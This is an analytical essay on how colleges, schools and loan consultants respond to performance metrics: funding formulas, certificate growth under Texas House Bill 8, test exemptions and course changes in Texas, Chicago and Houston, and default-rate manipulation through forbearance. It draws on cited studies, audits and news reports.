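This is the most detailed evidence of the three, and it makes a large general loss of access unlikely. The exception is harder to interpret, because one would expect selection to increase with the money at stake, but it appears only where the stakes were low. Rosinger and colleagues note that low-stakes states were less likely to have equity bonuses, which might explain the exception. Chance might also explain it, since four student groups, two levels of funding and eight categories of university make 64 possible estimates, and about three would be significant at the 5% level even if performance funding had no effect anywhere.

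Several differences between the studies could explain their different results. In a study of one state, the effects of the funding formula are hard to separate from those of anything else that changed there at the same time, such as a university's decision to become more selective to improve its reputation. A national study averages out local events, but it also averages strong formulas with weak ones, and universities that struggle to fill their places with universities that turn away thousands of applicants. Only the latter can easily swap a weak applicant for a strong one. The studies also measure different outcomes, since a university can raise its required test scores and still enrol as many low-income students as before by choosing better-prepared ones.

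The Tennessee interviews suggest that more money does not always mean more selection. Tennessee had the most at stake of the three states in the interviews, but only three people there mentioned tighter admissions, compared with 39 in Ohio and 26 in Indiana. One Tennessee faculty member said that raising admission standards would go directly against the state's goal of more graduates.

### What the equity bonuses did

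In Tennessee, equity bonuses moved an average of about 4% of a college's allocation and as much as 12%, so they might also have helped there. But administrators at four Tennessee institutions, one in Indiana and one in Ohio told Lahr and colleagues that the bonuses had little influence on what they did. The Indiana administrator, whose university had gained from the bonus, said of low-income students, "Those are our students anyway."

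Rosinger and colleagues likewise found that an equity bonus was generally not enough to raise enrolment in the group it was meant for. The one partial exception was bonuses for racial minorities, which seemed to raise minority enrolment at less selective universities.

The bonus may be too small. A college with one place left might have to choose between a well-prepared applicant with a 70% chance of graduating and a less prepared one with a 40% chance. With a 25% bonus, the expected payment for the second applicant is 0.5 of a standard payment (0.4 × 1.25), compared with 0.7 for the first. The bonus would have to be 75% to make the expected payments equal. And if the state pays the bonus for low income rather than poor preparation, the college can collect it without extra risk by admitting well-prepared low-income applicants.

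A bonus that doesn't raise enrolment could still be useful if it prevents a fall. There is some support for this at two-year colleges. In *More STEM Credentials at What Cost?*, Sultana (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that equity bonuses at these colleges have had visible effects on enrolment and can inhibit cream-skimming.

### Why certificates multiply

Community colleges can't easily choose their students, so a more natural response for them is to change what counts as a success, for instance by making courses easier to pass. In the interviews, 59 people raised the possibility of weaker academic standards, and 18 said it had happened. Of the 32 who worried about easier grading, only three reported that it was occurring. Cutting the credits required for a degree was more common, with 11 reports, but that can be a good reform if the credits weren't needed.

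Colleges can earn this funding more easily by awarding certificates. Li and Kennedy (2018), in *Performance Funding Policy Effects on Community College Outcomes*, found that all but three of the state formulas paid a college as much for a certificate as for an associate degree. A short-term certificate takes less than a year of study, while a degree normally takes two years full time, so the certificate costs the college less and fewer students drop out before finishing.

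A college can award more certificates in several ways, with different effects on students. It can award one automatically once a student passes enough courses on the way to a degree. This raises the college's count, but the only effect on students is that those who later drop out have a certificate to show employers. The college can also steer students who would otherwise have started a degree into a certificate programme, which may leave them much worse off.

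Short certificates vary in how much they are worth to students. In Kentucky, according to one of the studies Li and Kennedy review, they raised earnings by 7% for women and 5% for men, while associate degrees raised them by 56% and 24%. In North Carolina, people with short certificates earned about $300 less a quarter than people who had taken some courses and left without a credential. The certificate itself is unlikely to have lowered earnings, so the comparison probably reflects differences in who takes one. In Washington State, men with a short certificate in protective services earned 22% more.

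Li and Kennedy followed 751 two-year colleges from 1990 to 2013 and compared those in states that adopted performance funding with the rest. On average, the policy had no significant effect on short certificates, certificates of one to two years, or associate degrees. They also divided the policies into four types, mainly by how much money was at stake.

| Type of policy | Short certificates | Associate degrees |
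|---|---|---|
| Under 5% of funding, as a bonus | −1% | −2% |
| Under 5%, from the ordinary grant | −6% | +3% |
| 5% to 24.9% | +71% | −8% |
| 25% or more | +37% | −18% |

The 71% estimate is the most striking but one of the least reliable, because its standard error is so large that the data are compatible with anything from a small decline to a tripling. The two estimates for the strongest policies are more reliable, with 95% ranges of roughly 5% to 80% more short certificates and 11% to 24% fewer associate degrees.

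Li and Kennedy think colleges were taking "a path of least resistance" to the money. That is a reasonable explanation for the increase in certificates, but it fits the fall in degrees less well. The average college awarded 141 short certificates and 534 associate degrees a year. For that college, the estimates amount to about 52 more certificates and 95 fewer degrees. If the state paid the same for a certificate as for a degree, the college would have lost money on the change.

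The timing is also odd. The fall in degrees was already 16% in the first year, which Li and Kennedy count from the policy's adoption, sometimes before any money was paid out under it. Most of that year's graduates must have enrolled before the policy was adopted. Some students might have stopped early with a certificate, but something else may also have been happening in the states that adopted strong formulas. Li and Kennedy found no significant sign that states adopting performance funding were already on a different path, but they tested all the policies together, not the strong ones separately.

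So the evidence that colleges awarded more certificates is stronger than the evidence that certificates replaced degrees. An earlier study of Washington State, which Li and Kennedy also describe, found the same rise in short certificates but no change in associate degrees. The state's own board attributed part of the growth to better record-keeping and found that the growth was concentrated in fields that led to better-paid jobs. Washington nevertheless tightened its rule in December 2012 to credit short certificates only if they led to middle- or higher-wage jobs or to a further credential.

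According to a review covered in Campus Technology's *Performance Funding Has Unintended Consequences* (2018), two-year colleges in several states seemed to be exploiting formulas that didn't specify which credentials deserved full funding. Sultana studied bonuses for credentials in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, using data on 691 two-year colleges from 1997 to 2020. She found that the total number of these credentials did not change, but colleges shifted from long programmes to medium-length ones. Her study is a working paper and covers only a few years after many of the bonuses began.

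### Texas since 2023

Texas had paid its community colleges mainly for hours of teaching since 1973. In 2013 it added a formula based on student progress, which eventually determined about 17% of the money. House Bill 8, which passed unanimously in 2023, replaced both with the price list above.

Some colleges responded as the legislature must have hoped. The Texas Tribune's *Five ways a funding overhaul has transformed Texas community colleges* reports that Laredo College took on nearly 80 current and former students to advise their classmates. Austin Community College used its new money to waive tuition for local high school graduates, and Dallas College worked with three universities to settle which of its courses would count towards a bachelor's degree.

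Atkins works for Texas 2036, an advocacy group that helped lead the campaign for the law. She reports that colleges awarded 22.3% more credentials in fiscal year 2025 than in 2023, the last year before the new formula. (The increase is 23.7% when calculated from her rounded totals of 98,400 and 121,700.) Credentials in high-demand fields rose by 26%, and 43 of the 50 college districts awarded more credentials than before. Certificates made up about 53% of the total growth and nearly 74% of the growth in high-demand fields.

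Supporters see this as the policy working. The state deliberately doubled its payment for certificates in fields where it expects jobs to grow, and colleges produced more of them. A working adult may want a one-year course in a trade far more than a two-year degree. Many certificates also count towards a later degree, so taking one doesn't necessarily mean giving anything up. On this view, Li and Kennedy's worry applies less to Texas, because its formula pays more for a degree than for a certificate and includes a test of whether credentials are worth having.

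Certificates are still the cheaper way for colleges to earn the money, measured by price per credit hour. It is also unclear how much of the growth the law caused. Texas colleges awarded 125,871 credentials in 2019, before the pandemic, and 95,216 in 2022. The 2025 figure is still below the 2019 one, so much of the increase could be recovery, and Atkins does not compare Texas colleges with those in other states. Enrolment growth cannot explain all of the increase, since enrolment rose by only about 3.5% between the autumns of 2022 and 2024.

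The recovery has been uneven. Colleges awarded more certificates in 2025 than at the pre-pandemic peak, but the total number of certificates and degrees was still below its 2019 level, so they awarded fewer degrees than in 2019. State funding for transfers and for students enrolled jointly at a college and a university fell by about 21% between 2024 and 2025. The state doesn't seem to have changed the rate it pays per transfer, so it probably paid colleges for fewer of them. Atkins may well be right to suggest that transfers take longer to respond.

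Credential counts also exceed the number of graduates because some students earn more than one. In 2024, Texas community colleges awarded about 1.9 credentials for each student who received any, up from 1.75 in 2014. That increase alone would raise the credential count by nearly 9% with no additional graduates. Most of that decade came before House Bill 8, so the law didn't start the practice, but under it the state now pays colleges for the additional credentials.

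The other large change is that more high school students are taking college courses, which changes the makeup of the group being counted. Their number rose by 20% between 2023 and 2025, to about 282,000. At Kilgore College it more than doubled, and high school students are now the majority there. The law made these courses free for low-income students, which benefits them. It also set the same standard rate, $3,500, for a high school student who completes 15 credit hours as for a student who completes an associate degree. A college receives more for the degree if it is in a high-demand field or the student is 25 or older.

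Atkins cites research in which students who had taken at least 15 such hours, including mathematics or English, were 61% more likely to finish a degree or certificate within six years of leaving high school. But teenagers who sign up for college courses are likely to be unusually keen and well prepared, and many would have graduated without them, so this comparison doesn't show how many extra graduates the state is paying for.

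Texas could settle much of the argument about certificates by collecting more data. The simplest step would be to count people rather than awards. The state could also compare the earnings of students who received one of the new certificates with those of similar students who passed the same courses before 2023 and received nothing. If the certificate holders earn clearly more, employers value the certificate and the supporters are right about it. If the two groups earn the same, the college has renamed work that students were already doing. Texas could also check whether certificate holders go on to a degree or a university as often as similar students did before the law. A lower rate would suggest that colleges are steering people into shorter programmes.

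### Redefining a credential of value

Under House Bill 8, the state pays only for a "credential of value". By the first full definition, from April 2024, a credential qualified if, within ten years, its typical graduate had earned more than people who had only finished high school, after subtracting the cost of studying and the wages lost meanwhile. Ten years is a long time to recover the cost of a four-month course, and Atkins says nearly all credentials passed.

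Senate Bill 1786, passed in 2025, changed the test in two ways. The time allowed for graduates to come out ahead now depends on the length of the programme, and is five years in Atkins's example. Graduates must also earn enough to support themselves, which the Coordinating Board set at $30,000 a year, with an easier route for some credentials in health care and education. The board used the median of the self-sufficient wages in the state's 254 counties, so a county with a few hundred residents counts as much as Houston's. Weighted by population, the figure would be about $36,800.

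The new test has applied to associate degrees since the 2025–26 academic year but won't apply to certificates until 2027–28. The legislature allowed the extra time because the state lacks good data on short programmes, and the same law requires the state to start collecting graduates' occupations and places of work. Until 2027–28, certificates, which account for most of the growth, remain under the lenient rule, and colleges have an incentive to award as many as they can before it ends. The Texas Association of Community Colleges, whose members' funding will depend on the certificate test, leads the task force drafting recommendations for it.

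Even a strict wage test has the weakness that the job training programme ran into. It measures how much graduates earn, not how much the credential added to their earnings. An experienced electrician who takes a 15-hour course will easily pass a $30,000 test, whether or not he learned anything, while a single mother whose earnings rise from $15,000 to $27,000 will fail it. If colleges can choose which programmes to expand, the test gives them a reason to prefer courses for people like the electrician.

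## Schools rated on test scores: which pupils sit the test

An ordinary American public school must take the children who live in its area, so it has even less control than a community college over who enrols. But if the state rates the school on test results, the rating covers only the pupils who sit the test, and the school has more influence over who they are.

Many states rate schools partly on the pass rate, the share of tested pupils who score above a set mark. Suppose a school tests 100 pupils and 30 pass. Teaching one more pupil well enough to pass raises the rate to 31%. Keeping that pupil out of the test instead raises it to 30.3%, because 30 of 99 pupils then pass. At a school where 80 of the 100 pass, the same two choices give 81% and 80.8%. The gain from excluding a pupil who was certain to fail is about equal to the gain from getting that pupil to pass, multiplied by the school's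 current pass rate. A weak school therefore gains little by excluding one pupil, but a strong school gains nearly as much as it would by teaching that pupil to pass, usually with less work.

### Exemptions in Texas and Chicago

In the 1990s Texas rated each school Exemplary, Recognized, Acceptable or Low-Performing. From 1998, a school needed a pass rate of 80% in each subject to be rated Recognized, both among all its pupils and within every sizeable group of Black, Hispanic, white and low-income pupils. One group's results in one subject could therefore decide the rating. For much of the decade, the scores of pupils in special education did not count toward the rating.

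This meant that a few pupils could decide a school's rating. In a hypothetical school, 31 of 40 Hispanic pupils pass mathematics (77.5%) and every other group is above 80%. If the school moves two of the nine failing pupils into special education, the rate rises to 31 of 38 (81.6%) and the school is rated Recognized.

Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, looked for gaming by comparing changes in exemption rates between groups within the same school, and between schools and years with different rules. Exempting a pupil helps the school only when that pupil's group is near a cutoff and could change the rating, so exemptions made for gaming should follow the rating formula. A general increase in diagnoses of learning disabilities would not. Exemptions did follow the formula, to what Cullen and Reback call a "moderate" degree. The rule about groups was meant to stop schools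 from neglecting minority pupils, but it also gave some schools a reason to exempt those pupils in particular. Cullen and Reback see a tension between taking account of differences among pupils and designing a system that schools can't manipulate.

In 1996, Chicago's school district began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and making pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 repeat the year if they scored too low. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2005) found that special education placements rose. Teachers also held more pupils back before they reached the grades with a promotion test, and spent less time on science and social studies, which carried lower stakes.

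Reading and mathematics scores rose sharply at the same time, relative to both earlier trends in Chicago and scores in other large Midwestern cities. But younger pupils did no better on a separate, low-stakes state exam. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggests that the gains came from skills specific to the test and from pupils trying harder. These may therefore have distorted Chicago's scores more than changes in who sat the test did.

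Special education can also bring extra teaching, a different classroom and lower expectations, so a pupil whom a school places there for the sake of its rating might benefit or suffer. In *Causes and Consequences of Special Education Placement*, Cohen (2007) studied this by comparing pupils across Chicago schools, some of which could avoid sanctions by placing more pupils in special education while others could not, depending on their results before the policy began. This is more informative than comparing pupils in special education with everyone else, because those in special education usually had more difficulties to begin with.

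### Suspensions during the testing window

A school can also keep a pupil out of a test by suspending him during test week. In *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, Figlio (2006) examined discipline records from some of Florida's school districts over the four years around the introduction of high-stakes testing. Low-scoring pupils may misbehave more often or more seriously, which would distort a simple count of suspensions. Figlio therefore compared the punishments of the two pupils in incidents, such as fights, for which a school suspended exactly two.

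Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) reports 41,803 incidents at 504 schools in which two pupils were suspended. In 60% of them, one pupil received a longer suspension than the other. Throughout the year, the longer suspension tended to go to the pupil with lower earlier test scores. This gap widened substantially during the testing window, but only in the grades that sat the test.

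It is hard to see why a school would punish the lower-scoring of two fighting pupils more harshly during the exam fortnight, and only in tested grades, unless the test influenced the decision. Low scorers may have worse disciplinary records, but they have those records all year. Head teachers may want a quiet building during exams, but that would apply equally to pupils in grades with no test.

However, the incidents average only about 21 per school per year, and just a few of those would fall in a testing window of a few weeks. The total could be higher, because the comparison leaves out suspensions for incidents involving one person. Even so, the practice probably didn't change many schools' results by much, though it meant extra days out of school for the pupils.

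A spokeswoman for Florida's education department told Education Week that the tactic would no longer work because the state had based its rewards on improvement since 2002. This removes some of the incentive, but a school would still benefit if a pupil it expected to improve less than the others missed the test.

### Pupils near the pass mark

A pass mark also affects how schools treat the pupils who do sit the test. A school rated on its pass rate gains nothing when a pupil improves but still fails, or when a pupil who would have passed anyway scores higher. Suppose the pass mark is 50, four pupils are expected to score 20, 45, 48 and 80, and a teacher has ten hours of tutoring that each add one point. Seven hours are enough for the pupils on 45 and 48 to pass, while spending all ten on the pupil on 20 would not change the school's pass rate.

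In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) looked for this pattern in Chicago. They compared fifth-graders who sat the state test in 2002, when the results began to count under the federal No Child Left Behind Act, with fifth-graders who had sat it a year earlier. They grouped the pupils by their third-grade scores so that they could compare pupils with similar earlier results.

Pupils in the middle scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher than similar pupils had the year before. The weakest fifth gained nothing, and the evidence for the strongest pupils was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach found a similar pattern after Chicago's own reform of 1996.

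The pupils in the middle really did score higher, so this is neither selection nor a change in the counting rule. It is closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher, who divides effort according to what the bonus rewards. Whether the result is bad depends on how the teaching time would otherwise have been used. The weakest pupils lost nothing if the gains came from extra effort, but if the gains came from attention those pupils used to receive, someone has to decide whether the exchange was worth it.

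The level of the pass mark can also affect which pupils teachers focus on. If a state sets it so low that only the weakest pupils are near it and at risk of failing, teachers have a reason to concentrate on them. Pass marks have differed widely between states, which could explain why studies in different places disagree about whether such ratings help or hurt the weakest pupils.

### Gains and harm from the same ratings

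Most of these studies measure what schools did or how pupils scored soon afterwards. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed pupils who attended Texas high schools in the 1990s until age 25, so they could examine whether pressure on a school helped its pupils in ways that no rating formula recorded.

A high school's rating depended heavily on an exam that pupils first sat in tenth grade. The pass rate a school needed to avoid a Low-Performing rating rose every year, from 25% in 1995 to 50% in 2000. Eighth-grade scores also varied between cohorts, so a school could be at risk of that rating one year but not the next. Deming and colleagues used these scores to estimate how close each cohort would bring its school to a cutoff, then compared cohorts within the same school. This comparison removes the effect of lasting differences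 between schools, such as the neighbourhood.

Where a school risked a Low-Performing rating, its pupils scored higher on the exam. Years later they were more likely to have gone to college and to have completed a four-year degree, and they earned roughly 1% more at 25. The earnings gain is small for any one person, but the exam had evidently measured something that lasted. These results are the best evidence in this literature that rating schools on a crude pass rate can do good.

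Pressure to reach a higher rating had no overall effect, but it had large negative effects on the education and earnings of the lowest-scoring pupils. Schools under this pressure had responded by moving more of their weak pupils into special education, where the scores did not count. In an account for general readers, Deming (2016) writes that schools can improve their results by reclassifying pupils, exempting them in other ways and encouraging them to drop out.

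One possible explanation for the difference is the number of pupils a school would have to exempt. A school with 400 tested pupils and a pass rate of 45% would have to exempt 40 failing pupils to reach 50%, which is hard to do unnoticed. A school of the same size at 78% would have to exempt only ten to reach 80%. The first school therefore more or less has to improve its teaching to reach the threshold. Fear of sanctions may also lead a school to teach better where the prospect of praise would not.

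It is less certain that special education itself did the harm. The weak pupils at these schools may also have lost out because teachers focused on classmates nearer the pass mark, or because staff expected less of them. All three could have affected the same pupils, and comparing cohorts shows only the combined effect.

In England the concern is about pupils who leave a school before their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. A school's published results cover the pupils on its roll in January of their final year, so a pupil who leaves before then doesn't affect them. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, defines "off-rolling" as removing a pupil, or pushing the parents to do so, mainly for the school's own benefit. In 2018 Ofsted reported that about 19,000 pupils, or 4% of the year group, had left their school's roll between January 2016, in their second-to-last year before the exams, and January 2017,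 in their last. Around half of them did not reappear at another state-funded school. Some pupils will have emigrated, moved to private schools or chosen home education for good reasons, so 19,000 is an upper limit on off-rolling in that period. Ofsted found about 300 schools with unusually high numbers of departures.

### Houston's dropout records

In the 1990s Houston was the most famous success of the Texas rating system, and journalists and politicians spoke of a "Houston miracle". Test scores rose, the official dropout rate fell to 1.5%, and the district's superintendent, Rod Paige, became the federal education secretary in 2001.

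In 2003 state auditors checked the records of 16 of the city's middle and high schools. About 5,500 pupils had left those schools in the 2000–01 school year, and the auditors concluded that the schools should have counted almost 3,000 of them as dropouts but had not. Staff had recorded, often without evidence, that pupils left for other reasons, such as a move to another school. One school, Sharpstown High, had reported no dropouts.

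Schools in this case had applied the counting rule falsely. The departures also changed which pupils were counted, because pupils who have left do not sit the test. The audit showed that nobody could assess the district's test gains without knowing what had happened to the pupils who had left, but it did not show that the gains were false.

### Houston under state control

Texas can replace the leadership of a school district that persistently fails the state's standards. It did this in Houston in June 2023, installing its own board and a new superintendent, Mike Miles. The Texas Tribune (2023) reported that when schools reopened that August, 28 of them had a new timetable and more money for staff under Miles's New Education System. Lessons at these schools are scripted centrally and include frequent short tests. According to the Defender Network, the system covered 130 schools by its second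 year, 45 more than in the first.

In June 2024 Miles told Click2Houston (2024) that the district's growth in reading and mathematics was "probably the highest growth of any urban district in the history of Texas". In *STAAR Results Rise as More HISD High Schoolers are Taking Advanced Courses*, the district (Houston ISD) reports a third consecutive year of gains in the high school exams of STAAR, the state test. The 2026 results in the table come from Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026), and the 2025 figures were calculated by subtraction.

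| Exam | Passed in 2025 | Passed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| English I | 61% | 69% |
| English II | 68% | 71% |
| Algebra I | 77% | 82% |
| Biology | 91% | 94% |

The pass rate in U.S. history fell by one point. The Texas Tribune reports that after three years of state control, Houston was ahead of Texas as a whole in algebra, biology and U.S. history.

Critics accuse the district of achieving part of this by changing which courses pupils take and when. *The ‘Houston Miracle’ Shell Game*, a Texas Observer opinion piece by opponents of Miles's policies, makes three charges about schools in the new system. Citing the Houston Chronicle, it says that high schools delayed biology from ninth to tenth grade for everyone except pupils in the advanced class. Citing Texas Monthly, it says that ten middle schools cut enrolment in eighth-grade algebra by more than half, and that five of them dropped the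 course. The third charge, based on district and state records, concerns a mathematics course for eleventh-graders.

### Biology: a gain that should last one year

According to the Texas Observer, almost every ninth-grader used to take the biology exam. After the change, only the stronger pupils at these schools took it in ninth grade, while thousands of others took a science course with no state exam. The table shows the effect of such a change at an invented school with 400 pupils in each grade, where 95 of the 100 advanced pupils and 185 of the other 300 would pass the exam.

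| Year | Who sits the biology exam | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the delay | 400 ninth-graders | 70% (280 of 400) |
| First year of the delay | 100 ninth-graders | 95% (95 of 100) |
| Second year | 100 ninth-graders and 300 tenth-graders | 70% (280 of 400) |

The pass rate rises by 25 points although no pupil has learned any more biology, and a year later it falls back to its original level. The delayed pupils can't avoid the exam permanently, because Texas requires them to pass it to graduate.

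The Texas Observer describes pupils who missed biology as ninth-graders in the new system and were in eleventh grade by 2025–26, which implies that the delay began in 2023–24. If so, the 2024 biology results are the least reliable. Comparing them with the 2023 results at these schools means comparing a selected group of pupils with nearly all pupils.

The later results are harder to dismiss, because by 2025 the first delayed pupils should have been sitting the exam as tenth-graders, and the pass rate would have dropped back if nothing else had changed. A rate of 94% in 2026 therefore suggests either that pupils now know more biology or that some of the weaker ones are still not sitting the exam. One possible reason is that high schools that joined the system later would each have their own first year of delay. Some pupils will also have left the district or dropped out between ninth and tenth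 grade, and others may have put the exam off again.

The delayed pupils are also a year older when they sit the exam and have had another year of reading and science. One could defend the delay on these grounds, since a pupil who reads badly at 14 may get more out of biology at 15. But the delay leaves her one year less for chemistry and physics.

A fairer measure would be the percentage of all pupils starting ninth grade in a given year who had passed biology by the end of tenth grade. In the invented school, this is 70% with or without the delay. The state publishes how many pupils each school tests, so anyone can see whether the tested group has shrunk. But public figures don't follow individual pupils from one year to the next, so outsiders can only estimate the fairer measure.

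### Algebra: stronger pupils in an easier test

In Texas, a pupil who takes algebra in eighth grade sits the Algebra I exam instead of the ordinary eighth-grade mathematics test, so a school that drops the course moves strong pupils into the ordinary test. Suppose a middle school has 200 eighth-graders. Of the 160 who take the ordinary test, 80 pass (50%), and of the 40 who take Algebra I, 36 pass. If the school drops algebra and all 40 pass the ordinary test, the pass rate on that test rises to 120 of 200 (60%), but those 40 pupils learn less mathematics than they would have in algebra.

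An analyst can correct most of this distortion by counting all the school's eighth-graders together, whichever test they took. In the example, the combined rate rises only from 58% to 60%, and that two-point rise remains because the ordinary test is easier. The state publishes how many pupils in each grade sat each exam, so an analyst can do roughly this calculation with real results.

A year later the same 40 pupils sit Algebra I in high school, which raises the high school's pass rate as well. But this probably explains little of the district's increase in Algebra I, which was five points in 2026 alone. The Texas Observer reports that hundreds of pupils lost eighth-grade algebra. If 500 of them joined 12,000 other high school pupils taking the exam, and 98% of the 500 passed compared with 77% of the rest, the overall rate would rise by less than one point.

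This effect cannot explain the 2024 gains at high schools, because the first eighth-graders whom Miles could have kept out of algebra did not reach ninth grade until that autumn. Good Reason Houston's *First Look* (2024) examined that year's Algebra I results using a higher standard than a bare pass. The share of pupils who reached it rose by nine percentage points at schools in the new system and by five at schools that had yet to join, so the new system might account for about four of the nine points. Comparing the two sets of schools is better than comparing the system's average from year to year, since the system keeps adding schools. Across the district, 38% of pupils reached the higher standard, up four points from the year before but well below the 50% of 2019.

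### Texas College Bridge: credit for finishing a course

The third charge concerns the share of pupils who are ready for college, a career or the military, which Texas uses alongside test scores to rate high schools. A pupil can show this readiness by, for example, passing an Advanced Placement exam or a college readiness test, or earning an industry certificate. Until recently, a pupil could also show it by completing Texas College Bridge, an online course designed mainly for final-year pupils who need extra help before college. The school received the credit even if the pupil then failed the readiness test.

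Three weeks into the 2025–26 school year, according to the Texas Observer, the district moved nearly 2,000 eleventh-graders from Algebra II, the standard mathematics course for their grade, to a course built around Texas College Bridge. These pupils made up about half of the eleventh-graders at the system's 16 high schools, and as many as 70% at some. At seven high schools outside the system, several of them selective, the share was under 5%.

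Here the district changed what pupils did to meet an easier counting rule. If half of a year group completes the course and none would otherwise have qualified, the school's readiness rate rises by 50 percentage points. The actual effect must be smaller, because some of these pupils would have qualified by another route before graduating.

The enrolment numbers come from official records, but the critics inferred the motive. One strong piece of evidence supports their inference, though it is only one family's account of one conversation. A school counsellor reportedly told a pupil that the policy was to remove from Algebra II everyone who was not certain to earn the readiness credit. Such a policy would place pupils in remedial mathematics for the sake of the school's rating, regardless of whether they could do algebra. The pupil had been in advanced classes, and she got back into Algebra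 II only after a state senator intervened.

The Texas Observer also cites two pieces of research on such courses. Rice University's Kinder Institute concluded in November 2025 that they do not strongly predict success in college, which is a good reason not to treat completion as proof of readiness. Good Reason Houston found that pupils who took them were less likely to complete a degree, but this does not show that the courses do harm, because schools normally give them to pupils who are already behind. The state has since decided to stop giving credit for Texas College Bridge.

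Houston ISD has replied to its critics that results rose as more high school pupils took demanding courses, including college-level ones. That could be true even if every charge is correct, because a district can enrol more pupils in college-level courses overall while cutting algebra at ten middle schools. The Texas Observer says that at least four high schools in the system also dropped Advanced Placement calculus and statistics. A district-wide total does not show whether pupils at those schools have more opportunities or fewer.

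### Which gains hold up

The English results are the most convincing, because none of the three charges affects who sits English I or English II. English I had the largest increase of 2026, at eight points. The charges also do not affect who sits the reading tests in grades 3 to 8, where nearly every pupil takes the test for their grade. But Houston still trails the state in English, and critics say that schools changed the order of courses in two of the three subjects where it leads. The state will stop giving the English II exam from 2027–28, ending one of the series of results that are hardest to distort.

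Even the English figures don't cover a fixed group of pupils, because Houston's enrolment fell from about 190,000 before the takeover to below 180,000 two years later. Enrolment was already falling before 2023. Public figures do not show whether the pupils who left would have scored better or worse than those who stayed. If weaker pupils left in larger numbers, part of the gain is selection, even if no one at the district intended it. If ambitious families left because they disliked the new system, the published results understate the improvement.

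Researchers could find out by linking the records of every pupil enrolled in Houston in the spring of 2023 to their later scores anywhere in Texas, and comparing them with similar pupils from other cities. Such records exist. Good Reason Houston (2025) describes a project with the University of Houston that tracks the district's pupils into college and work, but outsiders cannot download the data. The National Assessment of Educational Progress provides a partial, public check. It tests a random sample of Houston's fourth- and eighth-graders in reading and mathematics, whatever courses they take, and doesn't affect a school's rating.

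## College access to student loans: default rates and earnings tests

The federal government lends students money to attend college, and it can stop lending to a college's students if too many of its former students fail to repay. State funding formulas pay a college a little more for each extra graduate, but this rule has cutoffs, so a small change in the measure can decide whether a college keeps or loses all its federal loans. Repayment is also measured after students leave, when the college can no longer teach them but can still contact them about their loans.

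The measure is the cohort default rate, which is the percentage of a college's borrowers entering repayment in a given fiscal year who default within three years (Hegji and Bryan 2023, *Cohort Default Rates and HEA Title IV Eligibility*). Repayment usually starts six months after a student leaves, so the rate includes dropouts as well as graduates. A loan is in default for this purpose once payments are 360 days late. The Department of Education uses the rate to give colleges a reason to help borrowers avoid default (Federal Student Aid, *I am new to the cohort default rate, where do I begin?*).

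*Federal Student Loans* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office), lists the department's thresholds. A college with a default rate above 40% in a single year generally loses access to federal loans. A college at 30% or more for three consecutive years loses access to Pell Grants as well. Either penalty lasts for the rest of the fiscal year and the next two.

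### Waiting for the window to close

Suppose 100 of a college's former students start repaying their loans in the same year, and 32 of them would default within the three years that count toward the college's default rate. If the rate were 32% for three years in a row, the college would lose access to student loans and Pell Grants. The college persuades ten of the 32 to request forbearance, a pause in payments, until the three-year window ends. Its rate falls to 22%, although the ten still owe everything they borrowed and interest is accruing.

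This works because the department treats borrowers in forbearance as "in repayment", so the ten stay in the counted group as successes although nobody expects them to pay anything. Each borrower also belongs to only one year's group, so a default in the fourth year never counts against the college. Job training centres similarly chose favourable days to close trainees' cases.

Forbearance doesn't have to last the full three years. A borrower who never makes a payment after it ends still takes almost another year to default, so two years of forbearance delays default for nearly the whole window.

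GAO calculated that a full three-year pause in payments adds $5,130 in unpaid interest to the debt of someone who owes $30,000 at 5.7%. Over the following ten years, the monthly payment is about $385 instead of $329, and the borrower pays $6,742 more in total, an increase of 17%.

Default can be much worse. The whole balance comes due at once, and the government can take up to 15% of the borrower's disposable pay and withhold tax refunds. For many struggling borrowers, an income-driven plan was the better comparison. These plans based payments on income, sometimes setting them at zero, and cancelled any remaining debt after 20 or 25 years.

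### What the consultants told borrowers

Some colleges hire consultants to contact borrowers who have fallen behind. GAO examined nine of these firms, which together served more than 1,300 colleges. It read their letters, training materials and policies, and interviewed managers and staff at four of them.

Five of the nine firms, serving about 800 colleges, had at some point encouraged forbearance over options that might have suited the borrower better. Four sent borrowers unsolicited letters or emails in which the only form was a forbearance application. One wrongly told borrowers that the government could take away their food assistance if they defaulted. It also gave callers a script for telling borrowers to "stick to their guns" before connecting them to the company that handled their loan. Another firm offered gift cards to people who requested forbearance, but said it stopped in 2013.

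Eight of the nine consultants had no client that paid them to contact late payers after the three-year window closed. Four charged by the number of late payers they brought up to date, and forbearance was the quickest way to do that. One firm wrote in a letter that it could arrange forbearance by phone in five minutes, while an income-driven plan required a written application that could take 15 working days to process. The president of one client college told GAO he did not care whether the consultant encouraged forbearance, as long as borrowers didn't default within the window and the firm followed the regulations. Nearly 90% of that college's borrowers had spent time in forbearance.

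### How much the rate was hiding

GAO also analysed national data on borrowers from about 4,100 colleges.

| Borrowers in their first three years of repayment | Started in 2009 | Started in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| In forbearance at some point | 39% | 68% |
| In forbearance for 18 months or more | 10% | 20% |
| Not in default and had repaid at least $1 of the original loan | 66% | 46% |

At the 364 colleges whose default rates fell by ten percentage points or more over this period, long forbearance doubled and the share of borrowers making progress on their debt fell by half. This is what one would expect if these colleges were delaying defaults.

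The table does not show how much of the change the consultants caused. The recession probably led more people to ask to pause payments, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had found that loan companies also steered borrowers towards forbearance. The department suggested comparing colleges that used these consultants with colleges that didn't, but GAO said this was outside the scope of its report. More borrowers were also joining income-driven plans, and some of them made every required payment without reducing the original loan, which would explain part of the fall in the last row of the table.

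GAO then recalculated each college's 2013 default rate, leaving out borrowers who had spent at least 18 months in forbearance and had not defaulted. Officially, 35 colleges had a rate of 30% or more. Another 265 reached that level in the recalculation, and 261 of these received a combined $2.7 billion in federal loans and Pell Grants in 2016–17.

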